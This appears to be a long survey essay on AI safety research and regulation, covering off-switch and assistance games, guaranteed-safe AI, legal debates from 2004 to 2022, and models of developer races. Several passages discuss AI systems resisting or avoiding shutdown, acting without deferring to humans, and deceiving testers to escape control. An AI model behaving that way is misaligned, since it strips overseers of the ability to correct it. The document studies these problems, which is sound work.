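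Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features in a robot's model rather than too few, and should err on the side of obedience. They also propose a check in which the robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in the simulation, and calculates whether its model would have led it to comply with each order taken on its own. If it would often have refused, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying.

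This check does not catch every mistake, and *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much harm a single one can do. In its example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or -50, and the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that programmers made a sign error in the reward function, which leads the robot to value the risky action at 54 when it is really worth -50. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. She therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers her average result by 2.5. The other 95% of cases raise it by at most 1.9, which is not enough to offset the loss. Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the robot still values the risky action more than shutting down. The robot is uncertain about her preferences, but it does not consider that its own reward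 function might contain an error.

If programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown command, the human's expected gain is 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the situations where the command works if it can, and the expected loss then returns. Carey argues that people need a shutdown button for the case where every other assurance has failed. The button's safety should depend on one small, verified module being correct, not on the whole reward function and prior. This seems to me the most damaging of the objections to treating the off-switch theorem as a safety guarantee.

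Another assumption is that the human can see everything the machine sees. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop it. In their example, a woman wants an assistant program to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant does not. The assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern, and she does not. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

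| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | -5 |
| Version 2.0 | -1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human's best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of $(-1+5)/4=1$. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to $(3-1+5)/4=7/4$. Under the best policy, the assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking the human, even though she is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also construct cases in which giving the human more information makes the assistant defer less, and they prove that a machine that knows everything the human knows never needs to defer.

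Garber and colleagues argue that the assistant may harm the human by avoiding shutdown, even though in the model it bypasses her only when that serves her better. The payoff it maximizes may not capture everything she wants. The design was meant to solve this problem of a misspecified objective but can still suffer from it.

Philosophers have also questioned the theorem's account of learning. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that a machine might not value learning, and that even one that did might not learn people's actual preferences. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) gives a more favorable result. It proves that when the human is imperfect, a machine will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain, though in that model uncertainty alone is not enough. The incentive to defer also shrinks as the machine learns, so it may be weakest in the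 most capable systems, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether a confident machine is right or wrong.

Some researchers therefore treat acceptance of shutdown as a goal in its own right. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds a separate reward for keeping the off switch working. It also proves that a corrigible machine, meaning one that stays responsive to human correction, can still do harm, and that a machine can do good on balance while ignoring the people in charge. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems that show how hard it is to design a machine that accepts shutdown. Under assumptions that look harmless, an agent will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of its shutdown button, even when it must give up something it values to do so.

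### From toy games to Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) solved one with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. In this game, a player and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of the building game Minecraft, but only the player can see the blueprint. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns both of them a point, and each incorrect one loses them a point.

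A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues fixed this by separating prediction from action. Their network predicts the finished house and the player's next moves, and a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero plans from those predictions. With a simulated player, the assistant built about 27% of the house and reduced the player's actions from 200 to 158. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant removed others like them.

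This is good evidence that assistance games can scale, but the test conditions were favorable. Every house had an exact blueprint, so the training program could score each move correctly, whereas no one has an exact specification of what people want. The assistant also needed a model of how people play. Models that assumed near-optimal play predicted real players poorly, and the best ones combined planning with imitation of recorded games. The game had no off switch, so it did not test whether the assistant would let a person switch it off, which is the property that matters most for control.

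Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to extend the method to language models. One model would play a user with a hidden task, another would assist, and a third would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would gain by asking clarifying questions and gain less by fooling the user, because the judge would be given the real task. But the judge would make mistakes, and an assistant might learn to exploit them.

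*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) presents efficient algorithms that let a human and an assistant learn, over repeated rounds, to earn close to a set fraction of the reward the best joint policy would have earned. These guarantees apply to players who follow the algorithms, so they do not extend to a frontier model, whose weights come from prediction and reinforcement learning and contain no explicit list of possible human preferences.

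### Guaranteed safe AI

A related research program tries to prove claims about an AI system's effects, regardless of how the system was built. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper coauthored by Russell and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, describes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not. The AI can remain a black box if its outputs take effect only after they pass verification.

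The paper's main argument for this is that tests can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper also draws a historical comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later helped reduce the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

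Dalrymple and colleagues answer the obvious objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a proof covering $n$ steps still gives a probability of at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$ that the system stays safe. That guarantee can be weak. With an error rate of one in 10,000 and 10,000 steps, it is only 37%. They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a dangerous plan has to work along only one path, while a safety proof has to cover all of them. Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets others inspect them.

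Writing the specification may be harder still. Engineers can state fairly precisely that a robot must not collide with anything, but Dalrymple and colleagues ask how one would state that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the recipient, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute for harm may work well at first but fail once a capable system optimizes against it.

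In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would do most of the proof work. A system trained only on mathematics and computer science would write the proofs, and a checker of a few hundred lines would confirm them, so nobody would need to trust the system or follow its reasoning. AI has since become much better at mathematics, and this part of the plan now looks realistic. But a proof shows only that a system meets its specification in a given world model. In Carey's example, a flawless proof could show that the robot maximizes its reward function even though the function has the wrong sign. AI can also help write specifications by proposing candidates and finding cases where two of them conflict, but someone must still decide which candidate is right in those cases.

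### From provable design to legal requirement

In *AI Regulation*, his opening statement to a US Senate hearing in July 2023, Russell connected this research to the law. He predicted that researchers would eventually develop AI that is "provably safe and beneficial, which can then be mandated", and he wanted other regulation until then. He compared the predictability he had in mind to that of an airplane's autopilot.

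A legislature that took this step would first have to choose what developers must prove. Since corrigibility and net benefit are independent, a law that required one would not secure the other. A law that required benefit would also have to specify who should benefit. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study machines that serve several people at once and find that impossibility theorems about voting apply to such machines. People may also misreport what they want. Suppose two roommates want 20 and 24 degrees, and a thermostat averages their requests. If the first asks for 20, the second can get 24 by asking for 28. Fickinger and colleagues explore whether people mislead less when they must show their preferences through choices that require them to give something up. In his slides, Russell also asks whether a machine should count preferences such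 as sadism and envy, and suggests giving them no weight.

No proof can settle such questions, but a written specification would make the choices public. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this a major advantage because regulators and citizens could challenge a developer's assumptions before accepting its guarantee.

Narrower guarantees avoid much of this difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in permitted places. Carey's small shutdown module is similar. A law could require such safeguards without first defining what is good for humanity, though they would not establish that a general-purpose model is safe.

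No adequate proof of safety exists for the model itself, so the law has to decide who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Dalrymple and colleagues would put the burden of proof on developers above some threshold of risk or capability, as regulators do for aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices. Suppose a system would bring a benefit of 1 if it is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it is not. Releasing it is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below about 0.1%. If the best available tests can show only that the chance is below 1%, the developer may not release the system if it bears the burden, but may if the government bears it. Either result could be a mistake. The case for putting the burden on the developer is stronger when the possible loss is irreversible and much larger than the benefit, and when the developer is best able to produce better evidence.

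Testing alone often cannot produce that evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a driverless car covers a million miles without a test driver's intervention, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This overstates what the test shows, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of passing it. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about three million miles without a failure. The inference also holds only while conditions stay the same.

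Tests may be even less useful with a system that can tell when people are testing it. *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a *Science* article by Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), again including Bengio and Russell, makes this argument about long-term planning agents, which choose their actions to achieve a goal well into the future. Such an agent has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control if it gets the opportunity. A capable agent may behave well and reveal nothing in a test that offers no real opportunity to do this, but a test that does offer one is itself dangerous. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory so that officials can detect unlawful development.

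This is the strongest form of rule on development, since a good test result would not lift the ban. The case for it depends on the claim that capable planning agents will try to escape control. Thorstad's objections to the power-seeking theorems apply here too, and if he is right, the ban would keep useful systems from the public for little gain in safety. The ban's scope would also be hard to define. An agent that spends a day on a software project already plans ahead, and "sufficiently capable" does not settle whether the ban covers it. The argument implies that a regulator could not rely on tests of the finished agent to decide. The regulator would have to go by how the developer trained the agent and how much computation that took, which are rough guides to what the agent can do.

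## Early disputes over whether AI needs its own laws, 2004 to 2022

The lawyers and computer scientists who first proposed laws for advanced AI did so before there was any to examine. Between 2004 and 2022 they argued with engineers and policy analysts who thought such laws premature, unworkable or harmful. Much of the dispute rested on forecasts of how soon very capable machines would arrive, who would build them and whether a regulator could see the work. Several of those forecasts can now be checked.

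### Posner and the price of extinction

Richard Posner, a US federal appeals judge, was a founder of the economic analysis of law, a school that had often warned against regulation. But in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), he argued that governments were neglecting unlikely disasters that could end civilization, and he counted AI among the possible causes. *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*, a collection of passages compiled by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the subject, includes his prediction that robots might surpass human intelligence in "decades, not centuries". He thought that a robot could be destructive without being conscious, and that slowing technology down might be the right response.

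Posner used cost-benefit analysis, and applied it most fully to a particle accelerator on Long Island. Some scientists feared the accelerator had a very small chance of creating a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Stone (2005) sets out the calculation in *Anti-Prognostication*. Posner valued a life at only \$50,000, because people pay little to avoid very small risks, and counted 12 billion lives, half of them in future generations, so extinction would cost \$600 trillion. Without that risk, the accelerator's benefits exceeded its costs by \$400 million. A one-in-ten-million chance of extinction each year added about \$500 million in expected costs over ten years, so the accelerator should close.

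Posner's result depends on the probability of an accelerator disaster, which nobody knew. On his figures, the accelerator would have been worth running if the annual risk was below about one in 12.5 million. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007) lists official upper limits on the risk ranging from one in 50,000 to one in 500 billion. There were no estimates of the risk from AI, and Posner did no such calculation for it. According to Parson, he set superintelligent machines aside because they would need decades of scientific advance.

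Posner's proposal for an oversight board is more relevant to AI. He wanted a federal board that could forbid research posing an "undue risk" to human survival. The accelerator case showed why outside reviewers might be needed, since the laboratory had picked its own four safety reviewers, whose careers arguably stood to gain from the project. Slate's *Risky Business*, a hostile review, replied that people disagree about which risks matter, that only political negotiation can settle those disagreements, and that Posner's board had little chance of adoption. A 2005 review by the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener was more sympathetic but warned that preventing one catastrophe can cause another. That objection does not depend on when advanced AI arrives, and it became central to the first detailed case against regulating AI research.

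### Research grants or review boards

In *Accelerating AI* (2010), John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argued that restrictions would hand the technology to the worst governments. He was answering Bill Joy, a former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who had called on the world to give up research leading to very capable AI. McGinnis thought a treaty banning such research would be even harder to verify than nuclear disarmament, because a bomb takes a large industrial plant, while AI research "can be done in a garage" and there are many routes to the goal. He also argued that if the United States stopped, hostile states would have more reason to continue.

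McGinnis wanted the government to fund safe AI instead. He admitted that officials did not know enough to write safety requirements, or even to define the goal well enough to offer a prize. Panels of scientists would choose among research proposals, as they do for medical grants, and the program would start small and grow if it worked. He expected safe AI with a head start to help defend against dangerous AI. He also thought people feared AI because they imagined that machines share human malice. A machine might be indifferent to human welfare, but he thought programmers could correct this by making it weigh human values.

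McGinnis expected computer hardware to match the capacity of the human brain between 2025 and 2030, so he did not treat advanced AI as remote. His premise that it could be built in a garage has aged badly. Training a frontier model now takes a data center with thousands of specialized chips, which is much easier to find than a garage. His point could regain some force as better methods reduce the computation needed, and anyone can already modify an open-weight model on modest equipment. His argument about hostile states does not depend on the garage premise, since it requires only two rival governments with data centers. However, his remedy for AI that is indifferent to people looks too easy, given how hard it is to specify what people value.

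In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2012) called research into general AI unethical unless careful safety design came first. They proposed that expert boards, like those that review medical experiments, decide whether each research proposal concerned narrow AI, such as a spellchecker, or might lead to general AI. Research of the second kind would face restrictions ranging from supervision to a complete ban.

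They offered two precedents. University review boards had changed how scientists experiment on people, despite weak formal powers. In 1975, at Asilomar in California, biologists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA, including a ban on some experiments. Scientists then largely followed these rules, even though breaking them would have given them a competitive advantage. Both precedents are weaker for AI companies than for universities. American biologists who depended on federal grants had to follow the government's DNA guidelines, whereas the companies that build frontier models pay for their own research.

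The boards would also have had trouble telling narrow AI from general AI. Frontier models grew out of programs that predict the next word, and in 2018 such a program looked more like a spellchecker than a general intelligence, so a board might have approved the research that mattered most. More modest versions of the idea survived. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019), for example, modeled its committee on those that oversee biological safety in laboratories.

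### Scherer on what a regulator can see

When the lawyer Matthew Scherer published *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), Elon Musk had already publicly suggested some regulatory oversight of AI, but almost no law dealt with it. The paper gave the fullest early account of why AI is hard to regulate. Lawmakers first have to define what they are regulating, but experts had no agreed definition of AI, and the leading textbook presented eight. The meaning also shifts, because people tend to stop calling a task intelligent once computers can do it.

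The way people develop AI also makes it hard to regulate. Twentieth-century dangers such as nuclear plants needed large, staffed sites, so inspectors knew where to go. A programmer can work on AI almost anywhere, with collaborators in other countries, and use components whose makers never knew about the project. Scherer's example was scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code. On one day in April 2015, nine people made 19 changes to it, and the six who gave a location were in four countries. The finished system may also be opaque. Mechanics understand how a car's roughly 30,000 parts work together, but a buyer of AI software may be unable to detect a defect in its design.

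Developers often want an AI system to find solutions that no person would have thought of, so its behavior may be unforeseeable by design. If a system keeps learning after it is sold and then injures someone, a court might decide that the harm was caused by what the system learned rather than by what the developer did, in which case the victim would get no compensation.

Scherer still thought regulation was feasible because large companies were taking over the field. Google had paid \$500 million for the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014. He wrote that if computing power proved crucial, only governments and large corporations might be able to build strong AI for many years. That condition has largely held for frontier models, and it has also made it easier to define what to regulate. A law can apply above a stated amount of training computation without defining intelligence, although that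 measure has its own faults. Opacity has turned out to be a worse problem than he expected. He suggested making companies publish their code and specifications, but what a frontier model can do depends on weights that its own developer cannot interpret.

Scherer answered McGinnis that grants would not be enough. Private investment would dwarf any likely public program, and developers would still need a reason to adopt the safety methods that public money produced. Scherer proposed using liability to give them one. A new agency would certify AI systems as safe. Makers of certified systems would have limited liability for harm, while makers of uncertified ones would face strict liability, meaning that they would pay even if they had been careful. Nobody would need permission to build either kind. This could work well for a faulty medical scanner, but it would do much less about a catastrophe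 that cost more than the company owned. Scherer warned that acting after the fact might fail in such cases.

### Was it too soon to worry?

While lawyers debated how to regulate AI, several leading technologists denied that there was a danger worth regulating. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He argued that nobody can usefully solve a problem whose form is still unknown, and that talk of killer robots draws limited attention away from present harms such as lost jobs. Russell replied in *Human Compatible* that the world was already spending heavily on developing more capable AI. A better comparison, he wrote, would be a plan to move humanity to Mars with no thought of what people would breathe or eat there.

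Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI emerging in the next few hundred years. In a 2017 essay, he explained that people overestimate progress because they assume a program that performs a task also has the related knowledge a person would have. For example, programs in 2017 could correctly label a photograph of people playing frisbee, but they lacked the knowledge we rightly expect of a person who can describe it, such as roughly how big a frisbee is and whether people can eat one.

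Brooks was right about those programs, but a single frontier model in 2026 can answer such questions, write software and prove new mathematical results. His warning against inferring too much from one performance is still good advice for anyone reading test scores, though it has failed as a reason to expect centuries of safety.

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, wanted survey data rather than anecdotes, so in 2016 he asked fellows of the main American AI society when machines would be much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Of the 80 who answered, none said within ten years, 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said later than that, and 25% said never. Etzioni concluded that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that he had asked when superintelligence would arrive,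 not whether it would be dangerous. Someone who expects superintelligence in 30 years can still think that preparation should start now.

That reply was sound at the time, whether or not the survey was accurate. The 25-year mark falls in 2041, so the majority could still be right. But AI now does a growing share of the research at the companies that build it, and a government can no longer treat the possibility as too distant to plan for.

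Brooks also made an argument that did not depend on powerful AI being far off. He expected machines to improve gradually, so that people would gain long experience with lesser systems before any very powerful one existed. In 2020 Etzioni made a similar case, naming warning signs, such as fully self-driving cars, that would appear well before human-level AI and leave ample time to prepare. This is a strong reason to avoid writing detailed rules for imagined systems, but it assumes that progress stays slow enough after the warning and that governments act on it. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt had doubted this in 2012. According to LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, they thought that regulation might require an achievement as startling as Sputnik, but that full human-level AI could then arrive sooner than a treaty.

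### Would machines want to survive?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that warnings about advanced AI confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. He defined intelligence as the ability to find means to an end, and attributed people's appetite for power to evolution rather than intelligence. He also thought that stories about an AI misunderstanding its instructions were self-defeating, because they require engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains but too stupid to see what people meant.

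Brooks had also doubted that a machine could outwit society without understanding the harm it was doing. Russell replied that the machine might fully understand the harm but would not change its plan if its objective gave human suffering no weight. Scherer's article quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom making a similar point. Current models usually understand what people mean, which supports part of Pinker's case but does not refute Russell's argument.

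The sharpest exchange followed a 2019 *Scientific American* article by Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They wrote that machines would have no drive to survive or dominate unless people gave them one. In the argument that followed on Facebook, Russell returned to his hypothetical coffee-fetching robot. He said that if the robot had a button that would disable a person who might switch it off, its best plan for fetching the coffee would include pressing the button.

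LeCun replied that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. He argued that a designer would have to be extraordinarily foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, or without a way to add more when it misbehaved. He also argued that a second machine, built solely to stop the first, would win if it had similar computing resources.

Russell was right that an AI could protect itself without having a survival instinct. LeCun's stronger claim is that competent designers would notice the problem and correct it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's later theorem on regular correction partly supports him, though its conditions are strict. Russell doubted that people could close every loophole in advance, and compared the task to writing tax law, where people have been finding loopholes for thousands of years. Even if LeCun was right, the danger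 depends on whether every developer is competent and takes the necessary time.

### Sector rules and permissionless innovation

Some policy analysts accepted that AI might do harm but opposed laws aimed at AI itself. The best-known statement of this view came in 2016 from the expert panel of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI. The panel said that attempts to regulate AI in general would be misguided, because AI is not one thing and its risks differ greatly between uses such as cars and hospitals. It wanted rules suited to each industry and more technical expertise at every level of government. It also saw no imminent threat to humanity from AI, and thought machines with their own long-term goals were unlikely in the near future.

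Etzioni proposed rules in the same spirit in 2017. An AI system should obey the laws that bind its human operator, disclose that it is not human, and not pass on confidential information without permission. Much of the legal profession agreed with the emphasis. Haney, a lawyer, complained that legal scholars were giving regulators bad advice by urging them to concentrate on immediate harms and ignore talk of an "AI apocalypse".

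The case for sector rules was strong when each AI system did one job, but it weakened when a single model began to do thousands. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 classified systems largely by intended purpose, such as hiring or credit scoring. General-purpose models have no single intended purpose, so European lawmakers had to add separate rules for them before passing the act in 2024. The panel's advice still holds for most uses, since a hospital regulator knows more about hospitals than an AI agency would.

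Adam Thierer, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (first published in 2014) that people should be free by default to try new technologies, and that society should deal with most problems as they appear. He argued that basing policy on worst cases prevents the best ones from happening, and that this harm stays hidden because no regulator can list the inventions that a rule prevented. His main evidence was that the US government chose not to require advance approval for online services in the 1990s, and American companies came to lead the world.

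Musk argued the opposite to a meeting of US governors in July 2017. He said AI was a rare case where government had to act in advance, because by the time it reacted it would be too late. When a governor asked how anyone could regulate something so poorly understood, Musk said the first step was for government to learn more. A disclosure law would serve that purpose.

Thierer's presumption in favor of innovation works best when mistakes are small and reversible, as most early mistakes on the internet were. A company can take down a bad website, but it can't recall an open-weight model that others have downloaded. Thierer accepted precaution if someone made a compelling case for it and the harm was highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic. Supporters of oversight thought the possibility of a catastrophe was enough to shift the burden of proof to the developer, while Thierer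 thought critics should first have to show that the danger was real.

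## Competition between developers as a reason for rules, 2016 to 2026

Supporters of rules on AI developers argue that a company may cut corners on safety to avoid losing to a rival, even if it would prefer a slower and safer industry. Companies also have good reasons to fix unsafe products, since customers avoid things that hurt them, and many opponents of rules expect this to be enough.

### Why companies usually make safe products

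In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, set out both sides of this dispute. If buyers can tell how safe a product is, they pay less for a dangerous one or refuse to buy it. Accidents also damage a company's reputation and can bring lawsuits or burdensome regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and officials for years therefore gains by investing in safety. Its staff may also care about the people their products affect, regardless of profit.

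Askell and colleagues thought the incentives to make products safe were weaker for AI than for most other products. A customer can't inspect a neural network, and even the developer may misjudge how safe it is. Customers could wait to see which systems cause accidents, but that works poorly if an accident is irreversible. Some of the harm also falls on third parties, as when a car with faulty brakes hits a pedestrian.

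Competition adds to the problem when being first is valuable. A company loses time when it tests a model, delays a release or abandons a project that looks unsafe. If one company saves that time, its rivals have a reason to do the same, which can lead to a race to the bottom on safety. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they do not usually compete by skipping safety tests. According to Askell and colleagues, the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure together keep safety in that industry above an acceptable minimum. This is a good but imperfect precedent for rules on AI, because no test of a frontier model is as well established as a drug trial, which measures harm in patients.

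The argument also depends on there being an advantage to being first. Latecomers can often copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and Askell and colleagues accept that this sometimes outweighs the benefits of leading. In those cases, companies have less reason to hurry.

### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman presented an early mathematical model of a race between AI developers in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which a journal published in 2016. In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c-s$ wins. Its AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

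A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if another team succeeds, where $e$ measures enmity. At $e=0$ a team does not mind who wins, and at $e=1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning in place of a rival is worth $se$. The cost is extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is $\varepsilon/n$. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

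$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

or complete safety if this number is above 1. More rivals mean less safety, because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. More enmity has the same effect. A larger $\mu$ makes the race safer, because skill then matters more and a team gains less by skimping.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With $\mu=2$ and $e=1$, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

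| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about skill raises the risk because teams can see when cutting safety would help them win. A team that knows it is weak will cut safety to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will do so to stay ahead. More teams do not always raise the risk. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Enmity between teams is easier to change than the technology. With five teams and no information about skill, halving enmity lowers the risk from 60% to 20%.

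The result about information suggests that disclosure laws might intensify the race by revealing how capable each developer's models are. But in this model the teams race only once and cannot make agreements. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. That is plausible, because a company that has agreed to slow down will want to know whether its rival has also slowed down.

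### A two-developer example

A simpler example shows what a rule could change. Two developers each decide whether to be careful or cut safety. The table gives one developer's expected profit in millions of dollars, after subtracting the cost of any accidents it would have to pay for. The other developer faces the same choices.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 50 | 10 |
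| Developer cuts safety | 72 | 40 |

If a developer's rival is careful, cutting safety raises the developer's profit from 50 to 72. If the rival cuts safety, doing the same raises the developer's profit from 10 to 40. Each developer therefore earns more by cutting safety, whatever the other does, so both end up with 40 when they could have had 50 each by being careful.

If a government fines developers for cutting safety, a fine above 30 makes care the better choice whether the rival is careful or careless. With a fine of 31, cutting safety yields 41 against a careful rival, which is less than 50, and 9 against a careless one, which is less than 10. A fine of 25 is enough to keep a developer careful if it trusts its rival, but not if it expects the rival to cut safety, so the industry could settle into either care or carelessness. These figures assume that the government catches every violation.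 If it catches half of them, the fine has to exceed 60.

Companies might also solve this problem without a government. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation easier. One is trust, and the other four correspond to numbers in the table. Companies should gain a lot if all of them are careful (here only 10 each), lose little if they are careful and a rival is not (here 40), gain little by cheating on a careful rival (here 22), and lose a lot if everyone cheats. On these figures, a voluntary agreement would be fragile.

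The table also leaves out harm to the public. Suppose each developer that cuts safety imposes an expected loss of 60 on the public. When both cut, the developers lose 20 between them and the public loses 120. If each developer instead earned 55 when both cut safety, they would have no reason to sign an agreement to be careful, since each would earn more without one, but the public would still lose 120. Voluntary cooperation can at best bring companies to the level of safety that suits them collectively. A single company with no rivals would also neglect the harm to the public.

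### When regulating a race backfires

A rule that slows every developer can also do harm if the danger is small and the benefits of speed are large. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, used a model to work out when such a rule helps and when it harms. In their model, a careful developer moves at speed 1 and a reckless one at a higher speed $s$, but the reckless one loses everything with probability $p$. The first to finish takes a large prize, and developers who finish together share it.

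If everyone is reckless, the prize arrives $s$ times as fast but survives only with probability $1-p$. Care is therefore better for the group when $s(1-p)<1$, or $p>1-1/s$. Developers tend to choose care on their own only when $p>1-1/(3s)$. The 3 appears because a reckless developer takes the whole prize from a careful rival and half of it from a reckless one, which is three times the half share that two careful developers get. If recklessness makes development 1.5 times as fast, there are three zones:

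| Chance that recklessness ruins the developer | Better for the group | What developers tend to do | Effect of a rule requiring care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Recklessness | Recklessness | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Care | Recklessness | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Care | Care | Little or none |

These thresholds apply when the prize is near. If it is far off, developers depend on the profits they make along the way, careful developers do better, and a regulator may even need to encourage risk-taking.

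The warning is fair, but the 33% figure would be a bad guide to policy on advanced AI because the model leaves out gains and losses to people outside the race. Han and colleagues found that the zones stay the same when a setback also hurts the other developers. But if people outside the race can be hurt too, care becomes worthwhile at a lower risk, while any benefit to them from getting the technology early raises that threshold.

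A regulator would also struggle to know which zone it was in. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, proposed a scheme that avoids this problem. Developers choose whether to pledge to be careful, and the pledge takes effect only if both sides agree. A developer that then breaks it faces a penalty from the other developer or an outside institution. A developer that declines to pledge may take risks freely, but gives up the chance to bind a rival to be careful. In their simulations, this improved safety in the middle zone more than punishment alone did, without suppressing useful risk-taking in the first zone. The pledges are binding, unlike the promises AI companies have usually given governments.

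### Models of the race from 2026

Two recent papers apply this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

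Competitive pressure could explain why some executives warn of disaster while spending billions to build the technology, and why they ask for regulation. A rule binding all developers would relieve them of pressure they dislike. Their support for a rule is therefore weak evidence either that it serves the public or that it results from regulatory capture.

The policy advice is not simply to slow every firm down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that in a market with few firms, giving each firm more resources can reduce the risk, because each can then do more safety work as well as move faster. In a crowded market, more resources increase the risk. A cautious public project can also help by making private firms less hasty. Reducing the number of firms has drawbacks that the model leaves out, since competition usually brings lower prices and more choice.

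Gan tries to put numbers on the race. His model covers a "takeoff" period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Delay gives safety research time to catch up. A company in the race accepts one more month of delay only if that month reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi$$

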